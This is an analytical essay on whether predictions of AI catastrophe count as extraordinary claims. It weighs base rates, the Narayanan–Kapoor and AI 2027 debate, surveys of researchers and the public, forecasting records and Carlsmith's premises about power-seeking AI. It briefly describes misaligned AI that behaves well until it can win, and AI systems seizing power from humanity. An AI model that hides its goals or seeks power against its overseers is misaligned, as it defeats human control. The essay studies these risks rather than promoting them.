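Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by using evidence that does not depend on our survival. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction rate of around 0.01% per century. People also survive lesser disasters and can record them, and no technological disaster has killed even a tenth of humanity, so the past probably did not include many narrow escapes. But this record is much less reassuring about a danger that would kill either hardly anyone or everyone than about wars and epidemics, which vary widely in size. Some of those who worry about AI fear a danger of the first kind, because they expect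 a misaligned system to behave well until it is strong enough to win.

### Deming's definition of "extraordinary"

AI catastrophe would not be an extraordinary claim under the definition that Deming takes from Hume. Deming reads Hume as meaning that extraordinary evidence is a very large number of observations. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish that lead floats. But the million observations count only if they show the exact opposite of the claim. Before anyone had built an aeroplane, people had watched countless heavy objects fall. As Deming puts it, "a stone is not an airplane", so this was not evidence against flying machines, which, unlike stones, have engines and wings.

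He applies this very strictly. He writes that failed attempts at cold fusion would make a new claim of success extraordinary only if the apparatus and circumstances had been identical in all respects. If a single parameter has changed, a thousand earlier failures no longer count, and one success makes the record one to zero in favour. By this test, a prediction is not extraordinary just because it is new. Nobody has built machines more capable than humans, so no mass of matching cases contradicts the prediction that they would destroy us.

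Almost nothing would pass such a test, because no two trials are identical in all respects. An inventor with a new perpetual motion machine could say that the earlier machines had their magnets in different places, and even Hume's lead is dropped at a different time in each trial. The test also gives too much weight to new results. If one laboratory reports success with slightly altered equipment, the most likely explanation is often a mistake, and the earlier failures are a good reason to think so.

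Deming's point still holds if we ask for cases that are similar in the ways that affect the outcome. Stones lack the wings and engines that keep aeroplanes in the air, so they are poor evidence about whether aeroplanes can fly. Rearranging the magnets in a perpetual motion machine doesn't create energy, so thousands of failed machines are excellent evidence about the next one. Another of Deming's examples fits this version better than his own stricter version. Someone who had spent their whole life in the tropics might think it against the laws of nature for water to turn solid. Their observations of water would be accurate, but they would all have been made in warm weather, and temperature determines whether water freezes.

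Past technologies were less capable than the people who used them, and very few could pursue a goal without supervision. People concerned about AI catastrophe think that technology could behave very differently once it passes these limits. Sceptics who cite the record of technology have to think that the limits matter little, for instance because people control machines through ownership, law and physical access, however clever the machines are. The two groups disagree about what has kept technology under control so far.

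### The argument from novelty

Some critics say instead that AI is too new for any precedent to apply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says a probability can be soundly estimated either from records of similar events, as insurers do, or from an exact model, as poker players do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has neither a precise model nor a "useful reference class", so published estimates are only personal judgements.

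If they are right, sceptics lose their low prior too, since a low forecast needs as much support as a high one. Saying that AI resembles nothing in the past undermines the claim that the past gives us good reason to expect safety. A critic who takes AI's novelty seriously has to give up both the analogy with species and the record of 3,000 centuries of human survival.

A critic who thinks AI has no precedent may fairly call a 10% estimate of catastrophe unfounded, but has no grounds for calling catastrophe extraordinary, at least in any sense that depends on past experience. The lack of precedent doesn't make the odds even, though. If we gave every outcome equal probability, catastrophe would get 50% if we divided the future into two outcomes and 5% if we divided it into twenty. Any estimate therefore has to rest on direct arguments about how people build AI systems and what those systems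 are likely to do.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and argues that there is no rational basis for worrying about AI smarter than humans. She reasons that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us, because anyone who knew would already have done it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this would rule out concern about every technology that does not yet exist. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, the letter about nuclear weapons that Szilard and Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 would also have lacked a rational basis. We can't judge from one famous case how often such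 warnings come true, and many foreseen technologies never arrived, but this case does show that the absence of a working design is a bad reason to ignore a danger.

The critics' better reply is that we still need a reason to expect a departure from a long-standing pattern. Every decade brings new things, and life mostly goes on. If novelty alone cancelled the evidence of the past, we could never expect anything to continue. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers this as a general reason to doubt that superintelligence will soon transform the world. "Crazy things rarely happen," he writes, citing the maxim as a basic principle of rationality. He concedes that none of the reasons for doubt he knows of, including this one, is conclusive.

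The reply is sound. People who are concerned about AI catastrophe cannot just point out that AI is new and then choose whatever probability they like. They need a reason to expect this regularity to break, but that is much less than the mass of observations Hume wanted before believing that lead could float. Suppose engineers build a dam upstream of a town that has stayed dry for 300 years. The residents don't need to see a flood before they ask whether the dam is safe, and the 300 years should not reassure them, because the dam wasn't there.

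How relevant humanity's record of survival is to AI depends on why humans have survived. If the main reason is that natural disasters rarely kill a species as widespread as ours, the record provides almost no evidence about a danger that people build themselves. If people have survived because they notice new dangers and deal with them in time, as they have so far managed to do with nuclear weapons, the record is relevant to AI too. Both causes probably contributed, but only about 80 years of the record include any technology that might have ended civilisation.

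### Karnofsky's 2021 essay on the burden of proof

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) reviews the precedents that might make claims about AI seem too wild to believe. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that much of his evidence came from its reports. He focused on "transformative" AI, in particular systems that could automate essentially all the work of advancing science and technology. Most routes to AI catastrophe require something like this, but it would not itself be a catastrophe. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

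He at first felt that such claims needed very good arguments. People who react that way, he suggested, usually have in mind some simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, they might compare a founder who expects to build the next Google with the many start-ups that did not become Google. The reaction is still common. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, under the heading "Really? Really?".

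The comparison with other centuries had troubled Karnofsky most. He thought there was a 15–30% chance that this century would be the most important in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million. William MacAskill had made a similar argument in "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", but counted people instead of centuries. If the future is long, very few of the people who ever live can be among the most influential, so each of us should think it unlikely that we are.

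Karnofsky replied that we already know this is not a century picked at random. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we live very near the beginning, when more may depend on what people do. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He thought it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which would give this century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Raising that to 15% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180. He acknowledged a gap of roughly this size and thought other evidence could close it.

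The comparison is also circular when a sceptic of AI catastrophe uses it to argue that this century is unlikely to be humanity's last. The smallest priors come from counting tens of millions of future centuries, which will exist only if humanity survives.

Karnofsky then addressed the objection that people had been trying and failing to build such AI for decades. An Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors" described a hypothetical person who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learned only how much effort researchers had put in and whether they had succeeded. The report estimated what this person should expect in 2021 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a category that would include the systems Karnofsky had in mind.

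| AGI by | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% |

The method extends the rule of succession. The plain rule, applied to 65 years without success, would give 54% by 2100, because it assumes an even chance of success in the first year. Even with the lower figures, 65 years of failure were weak evidence, because research effort was growing so fast that the coming decades would contain a large share of all the work and computing power ever devoted to the problem. Karnofsky's estimates were higher than the report's, but not by enough that he thought they needed overwhelming support.

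Karnofsky took the objection from economic growth more seriously. The world economy had grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and a technology that sped this up many times over would be a sharp break. He said this made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one model based on that whole history projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He advised against putting much weight on those dates, partly because the model could not fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

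People also told him that enthusiasts had always said AI was imminent. A review of past forecasts found that excessive optimism about human-level AI occurred mainly from 1956 to 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, focused more on commercial programs for narrow tasks. So the history contained one clear period of overconfidence, which is weak evidence that every later forecast will fail.

Karnofsky's broadest complaint was about reasoning that is too general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and we should be suspicious of any rule of thumb that would lead them to conclude that they don't. The same is true of any argument from precedent that would be equally reassuring in a world about to end.

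Five years later, evidence about AI itself outweighs most of these priors. Williams notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and a mathematician at Anthropic proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. Decades of failure to build AGI are now a poor reason to think it is far away. The economic objection has held up better, since nothing like explosive growth has begun.

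The priors in Karnofsky's essay are about when powerful AI will arrive and how important the century will be, so none of this shows that such AI would be catastrophic. A sceptic can accept his whole case and still, like the sceptics in the Institute's project, expect very capable AI this century without a catastrophe.

### Normal technology or a new species

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is a reference class for the risk of catastrophe, but they use one for how AI will change society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they group AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy, over decades, because businesses and institutions adapt slowly to new technology, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 systems that use predictions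 about individuals to make decisions, for instance about criminal sentences or child welfare, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Using precedent to predict how AI will spread is consistent with rejecting it as a direct basis for estimating the risk of extinction. Many general technologies have spread through many economies, and historians have studied how. No technology has caused human extinction, so this history provides no frequency from which to estimate that risk. It can still support a low estimate indirectly, because if AI gains power slowly, people will have time to find and fix its failures. That argument depends on how well the comparison with electricity holds, and its conclusion is still a judgement about probability.

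In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario that Pinker quotes, published a reply titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that careful institutions matter less. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that such figures can mislead, because many people who try AI use it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

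The two teams disagreed about whether AI catastrophe belongs in a special category of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether its true probability is zero, and they include catastrophic misalignment but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answered that forecasters of nuclear war face the same difficulties. It argued that there has been one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would stop at that base rate, and that two teams of skilled forecasters had produced estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. On this view, the two cases differ only in degree. That seems right, but the degree matters, because forecasters of nuclear war know that the weapons exist and work, and they have a record of crises to study.

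The reply also cites the early weeks of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. The "growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a global pandemic. The "base-raters" thought the world rarely changes so fast and such curves seldom keep their shape. Cowen noted that base-rate thinking often beats expert opinion. He was unsure who was right but leaned towards the growthers.

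The growthers were right in early 2020. But the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing, so the 2020 example can't show which habit is better in general. It does show that a base rate becomes less useful when the process that could break the old pattern is already visible and measurable. Case counts met that condition then, and measurements of AI capabilities meet it now. There is no similar curve for loss of control, though, and the step from capability to catastrophe still depends on argument.

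By November 2025 the teams had narrowed a seemingly philosophical disagreement about the right comparison to one largely about dates. In a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and act on their own at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. The three signatories from the AI 2027 team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, because they expected developers to need slow feedback from the real world.

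Both teams, even the one behind AI 2027, expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, AI did so within a year of that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, credit Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, with an "eerily accurate" forecast in 2021 of how the technology would develop, but say that his predictions about its effects on society did much worse. This supports their view that AI's impact does not simply follow from its capability, but it also makes reassuring forecasts about society harder to trust.

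Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, maintained that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In November, Williams cited an assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Humans still take part in that work, and the acceleration may run into the real-world limits that Narayanan expects. If it continues without reaching those limits, electricity will no longer be the right precedent under his own condition.

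## Judging the claim by expert and public opinion

When precedent settles so little, people often judge a claim by how strange it sounds or how few experts believe it. In *On the Extraordinary*, Truzzi distinguished claims that conflict with what scientific theory leads us to expect from claims that are surprising only in everyday terms. He defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, but meant only the first kind. Most people find the abominable snowman stranger than telepathy, yet an unknown ape would change little in zoology, while telepathy would force psychologists to rethink much of their subject. Truzzi wanted scientists to use theory to decide how much proof to demand. He also complained that they dismissed some claims, such as statistical findings that reminded them of astrology, merely for resembling disreputable ones.

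Some of the disbelief in AI catastrophe probably comes from its resemblance to the plots of many films. But no accepted theory rules out machines more capable than people, or implies that such machines would pursue the goals their makers intended. No accepted theory predicts a catastrophe either, so by Truzzi's stricter standard the claim is unproved but not especially extraordinary. Deming, who rejected consensus as a test, would agree for different reasons.

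Everyday surprise can still reasonably stand in for a prior if it comes from relevant experience and regular feedback. When a symptom surprises a nurse who has cared for thousands of patients, her surprise draws on those cases, and she has often learned afterwards whether her hunches were right. AI researchers get such feedback about what their systems can do, but nobody has had any about whether machines smarter than humans would destroy us. Surprise at that idea may therefore reflect only how unfamiliar it is.

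### What AI researchers expect

Some critics assume that people who work in AI find the idea of catastrophe absurd. That would be reassuring if true, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its 2023 survey, it offered about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues payment to take part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% (2,778 people) responded.

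Nearly all respondents answered one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is close to AI catastrophe as defined here. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. On the version that set no time limit and named no particular cause, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

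People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked for this by looking only at respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and their median was also 5%. This makes it unlikely that a few enthusiasts produced the result, but it doesn't show what the 85% who never replied think. Even if all of them would have answered zero, the roughly 1,400 respondents who gave 5% or more would still be about 7% of everyone invited. So the survey leaves some doubt about what the typical researcher thinks, but it refutes the idea that almost nobody in the field takes the danger seriously.

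A larger survey seems to support the sceptics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024, about 4% of the 99,516 people invited, all of whom had published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). In answer to another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

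The two surveys are compatible, because somebody can believe there is a 5% chance that AI will end civilisation and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues show that few researchers are preoccupied with catastrophe, but they did not ask how likely researchers think it is. They object to such questions, which they say hide how uncertain and divided scientists are.

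Both surveys came before most of the recent progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might favour this because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, so the result can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe.

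Even the word "catastrophic" can mislead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated many kinds of harm on a severity scale. About 20% of the people whose invitations the organisers could track took part. The scale counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so a high rating is a much weaker claim than a forecast that humanity will not recover.

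### Why expert estimates are hard to interpret

Small changes in wording can greatly alter the answers. In one experiment that AI Impacts discusses, researchers first told people about some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Perhaps people who say 5% often mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. This reasonably supports the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but it gives little reason to trust the difference between 5% and 1%.

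Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the AI Impacts questions and to the role of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. The questions' wording might well suggest an idea that respondents would not have raised themselves. The open question that O'Donovan and colleagues asked avoids this problem, but it can't show what people think about dangers they did not name.

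Self-selection can also distort the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. The organisers adapted the AI Impacts question, and the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but people who attend such an event are hardly typical. Selection can also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism could lead someone to expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to do harm.

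Experts also have money and reputations at stake. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, this was weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people took it for a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. A company may gain if people think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it may also lose customers or face new laws, so its staff also have reasons to play the danger down.

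Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT's success increased both investment and concern. They also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, was signed by many academics and others who do not share the interests of AI company executives. This weakens the charge that the warnings are a sales technique, although academics' careers and favourite theories could also bias them.

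The difference between company and university researchers in the 2025 interviews shows how hard it is to correct for such influences. People at the companies may expect faster progress because their work and wealth depend on it, or because they have seen systems that outsiders haven't. If we discount their views as biased, we may also lose what they have learned from those systems.

### What the public expects

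The newest polls show that Americans are familiar with the idea that AI could escape human control, and that many believe it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

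The answers are hard to translate into probabilities. "Somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 70% to another, and respondents may have had different time spans in mind. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can consistently find a product helpful and fear what its successors might do, but many respondents may have agreed with an alarming statement without giving it much thought.

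More recent polls asked about milder claims. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. These results don't show how many Americans expect a catastrophe, because people can want protection from an outcome they consider unlikely.

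### Whether the claim still surprises people

Whether AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim by this test depends on who is judging and which version of the claim they are judging. A risk of about 5% is hardly extraordinary to AI researchers if it is their median estimate. The claim that AI will probably destroy humanity departs sharply from that median, though not from what a majority of Americans told YouGov. Superforecasters find even a 5% risk surprising. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the AI experts put it at 3%.

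Prominent scientists disagree as well. In 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", while the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. A critic can side with Mitchell, but can't call Hinton's view extraordinary on the grounds that no serious scientist holds it.

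Surprise can also fade without any change in the facts about AI. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger's estimate followed within days. Axios notes that influential people in AI had been giving similar estimates for years. Many readers who had thought of AI catastrophe as something from films learned that people who build AI believed it could happen. This expert testimony gave them some evidence, but AI was no more dangerous than it had been the week before. If people forget the news, the claim may start to sound extraordinary again, even though its probability won't have changed.

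### How well the judges have forecast AI progress

We can check people's sense of what is too far-fetched to happen, because the outcomes of many of their AI forecasts are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 2022 tournament's 169 experts and superforecasters on the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that occurred. The first three are scores on standard tests of language models.

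| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But a single mistake about how fast language models improve would affect all four, so the combined ratio may be closer to the ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1 that each result gives alone.

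Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. Superforecasters also overestimated some technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

The pattern continued after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Among his own mistakes, Todd included his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

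The largest error was about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

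Some forecasts have been much more accurate. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results and found that the median prediction was mostly close. It was almost exact on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed in 2023 the predictions that 352 experts had made in 2016 about 32 milestones, and judged their overall sense of the pace "just right". But experts' longer-range expectations have been unstable. In AI Impacts surveys taken 14 months apart, in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

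These errors are a good reason to distrust the feeling that some development in AI is too wild to take seriously. That feeling usually rests on an intuition about how much AI can change in a few years, and the intuition has often been too conservative on questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters deserve less deference on AI than their record on geopolitics would suggest. Their low estimates of catastrophe may still be right, but the estimates need supporting arguments.

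The same errors do not show that estimates of catastrophe are too low. Solving a mathematics problem is different from escaping human control, and a forecaster can underestimate what machines will do while overestimating the harm they will do. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so the most accurate forecasters so far do not clearly favour either side.

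Faster progress also matters less to a forecast for 2100 than one might expect. The median sceptic in the Institute's later project already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by then, and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires such AI, and the sceptic became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100 but changed nothing else, the estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. An earlier arrival could raise it further by leaving less time to learn how to control these systems. The size of that increase depends on how hard they are to control, which the benchmark scores that surprised forecasters did not measure.

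## Whether a safe outcome is also an extraordinary claim

An AI catastrophe would require more than AI that is hard to control, and survival also depends on certain conditions. Philosophers have laid out the case for each outcome step by step, which makes it easier to see where each side assumes something unusual.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examined one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

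Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
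|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable price | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
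| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith did not put much trust in the exact figure. His estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and choosing low or high values for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His last premise is more a value judgement than a forecast, and nearly everyone permanently losing power would be an AI catastrophe whether or not one accepts that premise. Without it, the totals are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

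None of his premises was extraordinary even in 2021, since he put the least likely of them at 40%. The most speculative question then was whether APS systems would exist at all. By late 2026, AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem, outdoing the best humans in at least one kind of research, and companies were competing to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is less clear how well these systems understand the ways power would help their plans, but few people would now find it strange to say that APS systems are feasible and that companies want to build them. Treating both premises as certain raises the product of Carlsmith's probabilities from 5% to almost 10%.

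Better capabilities can't raise the product further unless they also change the later premises. They might, because Carlsmith allowed up to 50 years for alignment research in his estimates, and there is less time if capable systems arrive early. Tests in which AI systems have broken rules also bear on the later premises, but no system has yet sought power on anything like the scale he describes.

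The superforecasters thought the early steps were more likely than Carlsmith did. Their answers imply a 42% chance that APS systems will be feasible, in demand and hard to align, compared with his 21%. But if all that happened, they saw only a 1.25% chance that it would lead to a trillion dollars of damage (about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas) and then to humans permanently losing power, compared with his 26%. They thought that after a disaster of that size humanity would keep or regain control 95% of the time. So their low overall estimate depends on confidence in how people would respond, and hardly at all on doubts about the technology.

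### Ordinary premises and multiplication

Some people deny that AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a forum post, derives catastrophe from five "axioms": AI keeps getting better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI, resources are finite, and people can't stop an AI more intelligent than themselves. The post concludes that expecting AI to be safe is the extreme view.

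Commenters replied that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test no claim would ever be extraordinary to the person making it. They also pointed out that the axioms assume more than they seem to. AI can keep improving without soon surpassing humans, and finite resources lead to conflict only if an AI wants the resources that people need. The axiom that nobody can stop a more intelligent AI is very close to the conclusion. The argument depends on the strong version of each axiom, but only the weak versions are ordinary claims.

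A sceptic can also grant that every step towards catastrophe is plausible and still think the whole sequence unlikely. If each of the five axioms has a 90% chance of being true given the others before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) points to a version of this argument by the blogger Rohit Krishnan, modelled on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors.

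People worried about AI catastrophe answer that this method is biased towards low probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to warn of such a catastrophe, calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith explains that it can arise because people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. He adds that people also dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability. The number of premises is partly the writer's choice. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

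The superforecasters' answers fit this worry. Multiplying their six figures gives 0.2%, but when they estimated the total directly they said 1%. Part of this difference may arise because the figures are group medians, whose product need not match any one forecaster's total. Carlsmith checked his own estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. He still got about 5%, though he acknowledged that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. A short argument can also go wrong, because a single premise may include several things that all have to happen, and these are easy to overlook.

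The sceptic's multiplication also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and those in which misaligned systems do terrible harm without seeking power. Five independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total chance of about 14%. Real routes aren't independent, since most need very capable AI, but the total chance must still be at least as high as that of the most likely route.

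Precautions can also work against each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting access to the most advanced models may reduce some dangers while making it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Removing one route to catastrophe could therefore lower the total risk by less than a sceptic expects.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues more narrowly that an AI able to do science and engineering could overtake humans through its speed, its mathematical ability or several other advantages, any one of which might be enough. Having several alternatives strengthens the case that AI will become very capable, but it does not add new routes to catastrophe, because an AI that surpassed us in all these ways might still do what we want.

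### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises is false. The paper describes four main ways that could happen and raises objections to each.

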